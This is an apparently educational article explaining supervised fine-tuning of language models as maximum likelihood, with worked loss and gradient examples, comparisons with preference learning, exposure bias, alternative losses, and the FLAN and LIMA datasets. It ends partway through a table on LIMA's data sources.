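# Supervised fine-tuning as maximum likelihood: why it needs a target response for every training prompt, and when comparing answers is easier than writing them

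## Supervised fine-tuning and the two things a person can be asked for

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a language model to follow instructions. Developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with target responses. A prompt is the text that the model receives, such as a question or an instruction, and the target response is the one answer that training makes more probable for that prompt. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), places SFT second among four stages of training. The first stage is pretraining on web text. The third uses instructions that each come with two responses, of which a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. The fourth trains reasoning on problems with a clear right answer, such as sums.

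People can therefore help train a model by writing answers or by judging them. Judging is often less work, but it is less clear whether this is always true and whether a model learns as much from it.

### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. Repeating these steps enough times produces a page of prose.

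Pretraining sets the model's probabilities. The training software goes through billions of tokens and, at each position, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer for each position.

A pretrained language model can answer some questions without fine-tuning. Given the text 'Q: Who wrote "The Origin of Species"? A:', the model finds "Charles" a very probable next word, followed by "Darwin", because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the web is full of lists in which answers follow questions. Pretraining helps less with instructions. A web page with the line "Write a short condolence note to a colleague whose mother has died" may well be a list of writing exercises, in which case the likely next line is another exercise rather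 than the note.

OpenAI's early GPT models behaved this way. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, reprint two failures. The prompt "Explain the moon landing to a six year old in a few sentences" produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old," and "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." Fortune (2022) reported that GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing request with more requests, about climate change and the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained that the model continues a prompt as though it were text on some random webpage.

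These outputs may be quite good predictions of web text, but the user wanted something else. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch. They point out that for many tasks developers can't train the model directly on what the user wants, because nobody can write the aim down as a quantity to maximise. Their example is humour. Condolence notes are just as hard, since most people recognise a cold one when they read it, but no formula measures warmth. Developers have to rely on evidence of what people want, in the form of good examples or opinions about responses.

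### What fine-tuning changes

SFT keeps the next-token objective of pretraining and, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, applies it to new text, a collection of instructions with their responses. It is called "supervised" because each instruction comes with a supplied answer. After training on enough of these pairs, the model is likely to continue an instruction with a response to it, where before it might have continued with another instruction. Training shifts the model's parameters rather than storing the pairs for later look-up. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the company's fine-tuning, which used both written answers and judgements, as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out by careful prompting.

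SFT needs a target response for every training prompt because its loss, the number that training reduces, is calculated from that response. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) defines the loss over pairs of prompt and response as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response. If a prompt has no response, there is no probability for training to increase, so SFT cannot use that prompt.

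A demonstration is a target that a person writes or performs to show the wanted behaviour. Labelers are the people whom developers pay to write responses or to judge them. Developers also convert old collections of questions and answers into targets, and have other models write new ones. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out research tasks, explains that they do this because collecting expert examples by hand takes a great deal of labour and money and is hard to do at scale. The loss has the same form whoever wrote the text and however good it is, so training on a clumsy condolence note makes that note more probable, just as training on a graceful one would.

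### One condolence note, two requests

Suppose a developer wants a model to write better condolence notes and can pay for some of a labeler's time. The prompt is again "Write a short condolence note to a colleague whose mother has died."

The developer can ask the labeler to write the ideal reply. The labeler then has to start from scratch and decide how formal the note should be, whether it should offer help, and if so, what help. Many kind and literate people find this hard even when writing to their own colleagues.

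The developer can instead show the labeler two replies and ask which is better. Reply A reads: "I was so sorry to hear about your mother. Please don't give Thursday's report a thought, I have it. We are all thinking of you." Reply B reads: "Please accept my condolences. Loss is a natural part of life, and it will get easier with time." Most people would probably choose A within seconds, including people who could not have written it. This choice is a comparison, a judgement that one of two responses to the same prompt is better.

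| | "Write the ideal reply" | "Say which of these two replies is better" |
|---|---|---|
| What the labeler sees | The prompt | The prompt, reply A and reply B |
| What the labeler supplies | A whole note | The letter A or the letter B |
| What the developer then has | A demonstration | A comparison |
| Who must be able to write a decent note | The labeler | Whoever or whatever wrote A and B |

Jurafsky and Martin explain that choosing is easier because, in general, people can prefer one result to another without knowing how to make either. One of their examples is ordering from a menu, which diners can do without knowing how to cook the dishes.

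SFT cannot use a comparison directly, however. O'Connor's (2025) university lecture slides, *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, represent the data for SFT as a prompt with a desired response, and the data for learning from judgements as a prompt with a response and a rating. The rating cannot serve as a target because it is not a response. The developer could use the winning reply, A, as the target and discard B, but Chaudhari and colleagues object that this loses the information about what the model should avoid. It also treats A as an answer to imitate, when the labeler said only that it was better than B.

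More commonly, developers first train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score. They train it on comparisons so that the preferred reply tends to score higher than the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the whole sequence to GPT-3, starting with demonstrations, then comparisons, then reinforcement learning. Labelers did not write or judge responses for the prompts used in the reinforcement learning step.

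A comparison needs two finished replies (the bottom row of the table), and usually a language model writes them instead of the labeler. This helps only if the model can already produce a reply worth preferring at least some of the time. If a pretrained model continues the condolence prompt with two more writing exercises, the labeler has no useful reply to choose. The RLHF Book's chapter *Instruction Fine-Tuning* treats SFT as the foundation for RLHF because most of the later steps, including collecting preferences, require a model with a basic ability to follow instructions.

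### The claim in its exact form

The case for asking people to compare rests on the following claim:

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target response for every training prompt. For some prompts, it is easier for people to judge which of two responses is better than to write one good enough to be the target.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target response for every training prompt. This follows from the definition of the loss, so no experiment could overturn it. The claim that comparing answers is easier than writing them is about people, and it may hold for one task but not another.

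SFT needs a target response for every prompt it trains on, but developers don't need one for everything a user might ask, because a model generalises from the pairs in its training data to prompts outside them. A model may never have trained on the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but it has probably trained on some other question about authorship. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that this can be enough for it to pick up the pattern of a question followed by its answer. Their 2025 draft describes the purpose of SFT on many tasks as following instructions in general, which is why the proper test uses tasks that developers kept out of training. Training on a few dozen notes to bereaved colleagues might well improve the model's notes to bereaved neighbours. It might also improve its apologies, though that is a guess. The definition of SFT doesn't settle how many training prompts, and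 therefore how many targets, this generalisation requires.

Comparing answers is easier than writing them only for some prompts. For example, one of the datasets that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce includes a question about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. A labeler who knows the answer can type "Salvador" about as fast as choose it, and one who doesn't gains little from seeing "Salvador" next to "Recife", because they would have to guess.

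Their sample comparisons include a more awkward case, a prompt about whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen reply is that it can help but may make you stink, and the rejected reply is that garlic is possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. Anyone can prefer one of these replies, but judging which better fits the medical evidence requires knowing that evidence, and a labeler who doesn't may simply reward the tone. So the menu analogy works well for condolence notes, where the reader's reaction is most of what matters, but rather badly for questions of fact.

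### Easier for people, or easier to learn from

Discussions of comparisons and demonstrations often conflate two questions. The first is which of the two takes a labeler less time and skill to provide, and which a labeler can provide reliably. The second is how much the model improves when it trains on the resulting data. The kind of data that is easier for people to provide can be the kind that improves the model less.

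In the condolence example, the comparison takes seconds, but a choice between two replies gives the developer at most one bit of information. The demonstration takes much longer, but it specifies every word of a good note. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe comparisons in general as convenient to collect but sparse in signal. The choice applies to the whole response and comes without a reason. A labeler who preferred A may have liked its practical offer about the report, or may have disliked B's remark about loss being natural. The developer cannot tell which from one comparison, and needs many more, over varied pairs of replies, before a reward model could pick out the right explanation. Some comparisons also take a long time, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that this can happen when two responses are nearly alike.

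Demonstrations show the model what to do but not what to avoid. In RLHF the model also produces poor responses and gets low scores for them, which is why Chaudhari and colleagues argue that RLHF updates carry more information than SFT updates. A reward model can also score any number of new responses with no further human work, so a few seconds of a labeler's judgement may influence training long afterwards. Their argument has some merit, but it assumes that the scores are right, and they also warn that a reward model can give wrong scores to responses unlike those it trained on.

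"Comparisons are more efficient" can therefore mean that each one is cheaper to collect, that the model learns more from each one, or that the model ends up better for the same money. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. If a labeler can make ten comparisons in the time it takes to write one note, an experimenter who trains one model on a hundred notes and another on a hundred comparisons pays for ten times as many hours of writing as of judging. With equal hours, the second model would get a thousand comparisons, and which model does better could well change.

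## One training step worked through: a prompt and its target

Suppose a labeler answers the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" with "It is Canberra". If each word is one token, the target has four tokens, including an end token at which the model stops generating. SFT trains the model to give these four tokens higher probability.

### From probabilities to a loss

A language model assigns probabilities to one token at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product. Call the prompt x and the target's tokens y₁ to yₙ, and let π stand for the probability that the model assigns. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, write the product as

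π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it. Suppose that, before training, the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The probability of the whole response is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036, so the model would produce exactly this answer about one time in 28.

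Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible, and here the observed data are the targets. Products are awkward to work with, because they shrink so fast. An answer of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability below 10⁻⁴⁸. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns maximising into minimising. The result is the negative log-likelihood, the loss that SFT reduces:

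loss = −log π(y | x) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

| Target token | Probability | −log of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| end | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole response | 0.036 | 3.32 |

The loss is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. "Canberra" accounts for more than two thirds of the loss. If training raised its probability to 0.5 and left those of the other three tokens unchanged, the loss would fall from 3.32 to 1.71 nats.

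### Which tokens count

The software feeds the model the prompt and the target as one string, so it could compute a loss on the prompt's tokens as well. Developers usually prevent this with a mask, which multiplies each target token's loss by one and each prompt token's loss by zero. The prompt still affects the loss, because every target token's probability depends on it, but the model isn't trained to make the prompt itself more probable.

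With longer transcripts, the developer has more decisions to make about which tokens to train on. *IQuest-Q1* (IQuest Research, 2026) describes a model with 320 billion parameters that works through a command line, issuing commands and using the output to choose its next step. Its training transcripts mix the user's instructions, the model's messages, its commands (tool calls) and the computer's replies (tool observations). IQuest Research computes the SFT loss on the messages and tool calls, and masks the instructions and observations. This makes sense because a model trained to predict directory listings might well make one up instead of running the command to get it. The SFT stages use more than 290 billion tokens. In an earlier training stage, the developers also set masks token by token, regardless of who wrote the text, which lets them leave out part of a message and train on the rest.

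A prompt without a target has a mask of all zeros, so its loss and gradient are zero whatever the parameters are. Removing the mask would train the model to write questions about Australia rather than answer them.

### What one update does

Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

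pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss at one position is therefore

−log p(target) = −z(target) + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The gradient of the loss is the rate at which it changes with each logit. For the target token the gradient is p − 1, and for every other token it is p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the target's logit rises and all the others fall.

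At the third position, suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Sydney", 0.2 to "Melbourne", and 0.1 each to "the" and "Canberra". The last column shows the result of subtracting the gradient from the logits once, with a step size of 1.

| Third token | Probability before | Gradient on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (target) | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.30 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.40 |
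| Melbourne | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| the | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.11 |

The probability of "Canberra" triples, and almost all of the increase comes from "Sydney". The logit of "the" also falls, but its probability rises slightly, because the probability of "Sydney" drops so much and the probabilities must add up to one. In real training, the software changes the model's parameters, which changes the logits. The same update therefore shifts probabilities at other positions and for other prompts, which is how the model generalises and how it can forget things.

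### Answers other than the target

The logit for "Sydney" falls more than the one for "Melbourne" only because the model gave "Sydney" a higher probability, even though both answers are equally wrong. The logit for "the" also falls, although "the" could begin a correct answer, "the city of Canberra". The gradient on the logit of each token other than the target depends only on that token's current probability, not on how good an answer it would lead to.

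The same is true of whole responses. The loss on this pair depends only on the probability of "It is Canberra". If one model puts the remaining 0.964 on "The capital is Canberra" and another puts it on "It is Sydney", both have a loss of 3.32 nats, though a user would much prefer the first model. A labeler comparing those two answers would supply the information that the SFT loss lacks.

Li, Li and colleagues consider a toy case with one prompt and three possible answers. The original model gives each answer a probability of a third, and the only demonstration is the third answer. The SFT optimum gives the third answer a probability of 1 and the other two 0, however good they are. They propose learning a reward from the demonstrations instead, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. This leaves some probability on the other two answers but, like SFT, gives them equal probability,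 because one demonstration doesn't show which of the two is better.

They also tried it on real data, fine-tuning a model on only the preferred replies from a set of human comparisons. On test prompts, the SFT model gave rejected replies a higher probability than preferred ones, while their reward-based methods got the order right. However, they compared the probabilities of whole replies, and every extra token lowers that probability. If people in this dataset tended to prefer the longer reply, length would account for some of SFT's poor result.

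For a related reason, the loss penalises trivial and serious errors equally. Suppose a target describes Sydney as "a large city", and the model gives "large" a probability of 0.1 and "big" 0.9. The loss at that token is 2.30 nats. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.1 and "Sydney" 0.9 in the original example, the loss is again 2.30 nats. The gradients are also the same in both cases, −0.9 on the target and +0.9 on the other word, so a harmless synonym and a false statement get the same correction. OpenAI researchers working on summarisation also made this criticism of likelihood.

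Over a whole dataset, the model learns to treat a synonym differently from an error. Some labelers write "big" where others write "large", so training raises the probability of each word about as often as it lowers it, and the model settles on a mixture. Hardly any labeler writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney, so training rarely raises the probability of that answer. The loss is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the targets the labelers wrote.

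### Copying the whole collection, poor targets included

The best possible fit to a collection of targets has an exact description. Let q(y | x) be the share of targets for prompt x that consist of the response y. The average loss on that prompt is then

−Σ q(y | x) log π(y | x) = KL(q ‖ π) + H(q)

with the sum over all possible responses. To get from the left side to the right, add and subtract Σ q log q. H(q) is the entropy of the targets, a measure of how much they vary, and depends only on the people or programs that wrote them. KL(q ‖ π) = Σ q log(q/π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model to the targets. It is zero when the model's distribution matches the targets' exactly and positive otherwise. Training can't change H(q), so minimising the SFT loss means minimising the divergence. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this both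 for single tokens and for whole responses.

The ideal result of SFT is therefore a model that reproduces the collection, including its mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the targets for the Australia prompt are "It is Canberra" and 10%, from labelers in a hurry, are "It is Sydney". Call the model's probability for the Sydney answer s and give the rest to Canberra. The average loss is

−0.9 log(1 − s) − 0.1 log s

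Setting the derivative to zero gives s = 0.1, so the model that optimizes the SFT objective is wrong one time in ten, just like the labelers.

| Probability of "It is Sydney" | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.01 | 0.470 |
| 0.001 | 0.692 |
| 0 | infinite |

On these data, a model that answers correctly 99% of the time has a higher loss than one that answers correctly 90% of the time. Training the better model on them for long enough will make it less accurate.

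In practice, the software can reduce this problem by always picking the most probable token instead of sampling, so that a model with s = 0.1 outputs Canberra every time. This helps only when most targets are good, and it makes a fault that most labelers share, such as padding, more common. The effect of poor targets also depends on how they are spread across prompts, because the model usually can't fit each prompt separately. If the hasty labelers answered mostly chemistry questions, the errors may well concentrate there.

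Sun contrasts this "forward" divergence with the reverse one, KL(π ‖ q), which averages over the model's responses rather than the targets. Forward divergence becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to any answer in the data, so minimising it forces the model to cover them all. Sun calls this mass-covering and concludes that SFT suits closed-ended tasks better than open-ended ones. Reverse divergence can stay finite when the model omits some answers, and minimising it tends to concentrate the model on the most common kind. In the example, a model that never gives the Sydney answer has a reverse divergence of only 0.105 nats.

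The reverse divergence does not repair poor targets. Its minimum in this example is also at s = 0.1, where both divergences are zero. The two divergences lead to different models only when the model can't match the targets exactly, which is always the case to some degree. The reverse divergence is also harder to use, because it requires the value of q for responses that the model generated and no labeler wrote. Sun describes getting around this by training a second model to distinguish the targets from the first model's responses.

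### Learning from the target's words, generating from its own

In training, the model predicts each target token after reading the target tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. At the fourth position of the example, it has always read "It is Canberra". When the model answers a user, it reads its own words instead, and with the probabilities above it picks "Sydney" after "It is" six times out of ten. The training pair doesn't show how to continue after "It is Sydney", for instance by correcting the mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that this mismatch makes small errors build up along the response, and that a loss that treats all target tokens alike cannot fix it.

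A popular version of the worry is that if each token has a probability e of being wrong, a response of n tokens has only a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of containing no errors. With e at 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), which traces the calculation to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, objects that it holds only if errors at different tokens are independent, and they aren't in a model that bases each token on all the earlier ones. The calculation also treats any wrong token as ruining the response, but many are harmless substitutions, such as "big" for "large".

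The theory is older than language models. In robotics, an imitator that drifts slightly off the road soon sees views that the expert driver never saw, and drifts further. In the classic analysis, the resulting drop in performance can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can need four times as many demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this is too pessimistic for a learner that uses the logarithmic loss, as SFT does. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the total reward has a fixed range, the number of demonstrations required need not grow with the task's length.

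The logarithmic loss helps because it measures the whole response. If only one target is possible, a model with a total loss of 0.05 nats reproduces it about 95% of the time, since exp(−0.05) is about 0.95, whether the target has four tokens or 4,000. But the theorem assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the expert exactly, and labelers don't all write the same answer. Foster and colleagues prove that when experts vary and reward accrues at every step, the squared dependence on length can be unavoidable unless further conditions hold. Length mattered little in their small experiments with text, though the result was less clear than in their simulated walking and video game tasks.

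*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect directly. A language model trained on Wikipedia continued opening passages from real Wikipedia text and passages it had generated itself. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have widened with longer passages. On the usual automatic measures, the two sets of continuations differed by less than 1%, and the gap stayed small as the passages grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Even when the words of the passage were in random order, the model soon returned to reasonable prose.

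This is decent evidence that exposure bias doesn't ruin fluency, but only weak evidence about correctness, because overlap with Wikipedia text barely measures whether a date or a sum is right. The model was also very small by current standards.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task in which every step depends on the one before. They gave the models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly. The researchers then edited the conversation history so that a chosen fraction of the model's earlier totals were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the fraction of past errors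 rose, and larger models were no less affected.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that the model adds more mistakes because a text full of mistakes probably goes on to contain more of them. This differs slightly from the usual explanation, which is that the model continues the text badly because the text is unfamiliar. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier errors.

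An obvious remedy within SFT is to write targets that contain mistakes and then correct them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and masked them so that the model would learn to correct the errors but not to make them. This did not improve performance much, even on simple tasks, and models that detected their own errors often repeated them. The researchers attribute the failure to the difference between artificial errors and the ones models really make. They see this as a reason why reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own attempts, does better.

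*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a more encouraging result about a blind spot, models' failure to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in a user's message. Fine-tuning on traces that include errors and corrections reduced this blind spot by 76%. The improvement extended to mathematical problems, even though more than 98% of the traces had nothing to do with mathematics. The two studies used different tasks and training data, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together they make it hard to say that supervised targets can never teach self-correction, though artificial errors may be poor targets for it.

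Exposure bias therefore seems to be a minor problem for a condolence note but a real one for a calculation with a hundred steps. It also affects what targets can teach, because a labeler who writes only flawless answers never shows the model how to recover from a bad start, and usually can't predict which bad starts the model will make.

### Changing the loss

Statisticians have proved that maximum likelihood works well, but mostly for models trained from scratch. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning breaks the assumptions of these proofs in two ways. The model already has well-founded expectations from pretraining, and the targets are often worked solutions thousands of tokens long, in which only the final answer matters and much of the wording is arbitrary. Training the model to reproduce every token may therefore do more harm than good.

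They replace −log p with a family of losses on each target token, where p is the token's probability:

(1 − pᵅ) / α

As α approaches zero this becomes −log p, the standard loss. With α = 1 it is 1 − p. The members of the family differ in how hard they push up the logit of a target token, and for a given α the size of the push is pᵅ(1 − p). For the Canberra example it comes to:

| Target token | Probability | Push with −log p | Push with α = 1 | Push with α = 10 |
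|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Canberra | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | almost 0 |
| end | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The standard loss gives the largest gradient to "Canberra", the token with the lowest probability under the model. With α = 1, "Canberra" gets a tenth of that gradient, no more than the end token gets. The paper also tests a cruder variant that keeps −log p but ignores every target token with a probability below 0.2, which would include "Canberra".

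That is a bad idea for this example. The alternatives rest on the assumption that a target token to which the model gives low probability is more often a word like "large" than one like "Canberra". If the model can already answer accurately on the subject, a low-probability token in the target is probably a quirk of wording or a mistake, and ignoring it protects that ability. If it can't, the low-probability tokens are what it needs to learn.

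Experiments by Li, Qiu and colleagues support this. They chose three kinds of training data according to how probable the targets were before fine-tuning. The probability was high for mathematics, intermediate for medicine, and very low for puzzles that spell words in large letters built from ordinary characters. For each kind of data, the table shows one model's results.

| Task and model | Mean probability of target tokens before training | Score before training | Score with −log p | Score with 1 − p |
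|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, and those for mathematics and medicine are averages over several tests. All four models trained on mathematics scored higher with 1 − p, by 4 to almost 16 points. In medicine the differences were small, and 1 − p was sometimes better and sometimes worse. On the puzzles, the models learned nothing with 1 − p.

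On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.0% before fine-tuning, 2.7% after fine-tuning with the standard loss, and 8.8% after fine-tuning with 1 − p. A smaller model trained on selected tokens did best with the 10% of target tokens to which it already assigned the highest probability. Those tokens probably contained little new mathematics. More likely, the model could already solve many of the problems, and fine-tuning mainly got it to do so reliably in the expected form. That would fit OpenAI's description of fine-tuning as unlocking abilities that a model already has.

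They also tried ordinary instruction data, with another model judging the answers. After a correction for length, the model trained with 1 − p won 41% of its comparisons against the standard one when both had 3 billion parameters, about half at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. They interpret this as a smooth change with the strength of the model and say that only model size varied. However, their appendix lists a different learning rate and batch size for each model, and the smallest model's learning rate was fifty times the largest's. The comparison at each size is fair because both losses used the same settings, but the trend across sizes may be partly due to the learning rate.

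The project page for *Beyond Log Likelihood* advises developers to check how probable the targets are under the model before training and then try losses that suit those probabilities, rather than recommending a new default. This is sensible, but as the paper notes, a model can be confident and wrong. A model that gives "Sydney" 0.6 may predict the rest of a geography dataset well. Its high average target probability would then favor the 1 − p loss, and the token it most needed to learn would get the weakest correction. The alternatives have not generally displaced the standard loss in large training runs. IQuest Research, reporting in October 2026, still used ordinary cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood).

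All these losses still depend only on the target's probability, and the model still learns only from the target's prefixes. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) changes that part too. It first shows that exposure bias is measurable in a 1.5-billion-parameter model after SFT on programming problems. The longer the model's completions were, the more their statistics differed from those of real solutions. A perfect fit would remove the problem in principle, as the paper acknowledges, but no real model fits perfectly.

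Their method has the model generate several short continuations, each eight tokens long in their experiments. A frozen copy of the original model then turns each continuation, and the matching stretch of the target, into a list of numbers that represents its content. A continuation earns a higher reward if its numbers are close to the target's, and a lower one if they are close to those of the other continuations. The second part stops the model from producing the same thing every time. This reward gives partial credit for answers close in meaning to the target, so "big" should score well when the target is "large". Ideally, "Sydney" should score worse when the target is "Canberra", but their numbers may still be close because both are Australian cities.

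On a standard programming test, the method did better than SFT and about as well as reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the code, without needing those checks. It even achieved a lower cross-entropy than SFT, which minimises cross-entropy directly. The accompanying paper, *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026), also claims that the loss has the same ideal solution as maximum likelihood, which would mean that the method copies poor targets just as faithfully. That claim requires the numbers to capture enough about the text, and the paper presents this as a hypothesis. The results so far cover models of up to 7 billion parameters. Although the model now learns from its own words, the reward compares them with a target, so a labeler or some other source must still have written one for every prompt.

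## FLAN, LIMA and Llama 2: where targets come from and how many are needed

Developers have taken their targets from very different sources. In 2021, researchers at Google took the targets for FLAN from existing datasets. In 2023, a team from Meta and several universities trained a model called LIMA on 1,000 pairs that they picked or wrote themselves, and another team at Meta paid outside firms for most of the 27,540 pairs it used to build Llama 2-Chat. LIMA became the usual citation for the view that a few good targets are enough. Later experiments give more support to the idea that a few targets are enough than to the idea that they need to be good.

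### Old datasets rewritten as instructions

Researchers had already built many labelled datasets for other purposes. They contain film reviews marked positive or negative, sentences with their translations, and questions with their answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, turned 62 of these datasets into instructions because creating so many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources.

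One of the datasets pairs English sentences with French ones, such as "The dog runs." with "Le chien court." A template adds an instruction to the English sentence, making the prompt "Please translate this sentence to French: 'The dog runs.'" The French sentence is still the target. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset, and the software picked one at random for each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For film reviews, a reversed template asks for a review, so the original input becomes the target. If a task had a fixed set of answers, the prompt also listed them, to show the model which wording the dataset expected.

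This way, Wei and colleagues could use up to 30,000 examples from each dataset, for as many as 1.9 million pairs in total, without anyone writing a new target. However, the developer gets only the kinds of answer that earlier researchers happened to collect. Many of those are a single word or label, and they are unlikely to include, for example, a condolence note.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model, FLAN, had learned to follow instructions in general. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, and for each cluster they tested, they trained a separate version of FLAN without that cluster's data. The version tested on inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) also trained without paraphrasing data, because the two tasks are so similar.

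FLAN started from a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters. The table compares FLAN with that base model and with GPT-3, which has 175 billion. All scores are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Test | Base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating English into French | 11.2 | 25.2 | 32.9 |
| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 73.3 | 63.5 | 78.3 |
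| Choosing the right ending for a story (StoryCloze) | 79.5 | 83.2 | 92.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 68.3 | 70.2 | 67.3 |

The translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and the others are percentages of correct answers. FLAN's scores are averages over several templates. FLAN did better than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when using the best template for each dataset.

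The last row shows one of the failures. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution. These tests ask the model to finish an incomplete sentence or passage, which pretraining already teaches, so an instruction adds little. Instruction tuning also lowered scores on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up these models' capacity.

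Training FLAN on bare inputs and outputs, without instructions, reduced its average score on four held-out clusters of tasks from 55.2 to 37.3. Adding more clusters to the training data generally helped, and the benefit had not levelled off at seven. Adding more templates, which are different wordings of the instruction, for the same dataset made almost no difference.

FLAN's results also hint at what the model learned from the targets. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, the base model scored 18.4 with no examples in the prompt and 55.1 with ten, while FLAN scored 55.0 with none. Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so the base model's parameters must already have encoded most of these answers, and fine-tuning mainly got the model to produce them without examples. French translation shows almost the same pattern, but inference doesn't. On the first part of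 ANLI, a difficult inference test, examples in the prompt didn't help the base model (39.6 without and 39.0 with five), but FLAN scored 47.7.

Researchers designed all these tests as well as FLAN's training data, so the tests don't show how FLAN would handle requests from ordinary users. Ouyang and colleagues later examined this by tuning GPT-3 on FLAN's data and trying it on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

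### A thousand chosen answers

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (training it to behave as users want) only teaches it which format and style to use with them. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is true, a small set of targets should be enough, provided that the answers share a style and the prompts vary. They assembled exactly 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

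| Source | Pairs | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites | 400 | High-scoring questions from many sites, each with its top answer |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Article title as the prompt, article as the target |
| A Reddit forum for short fiction | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing dataset | 50 | One example from each of 50 tasks, some lightly edited |
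| The researchers themselves | 200 | Prompts and answers written for the purpose |

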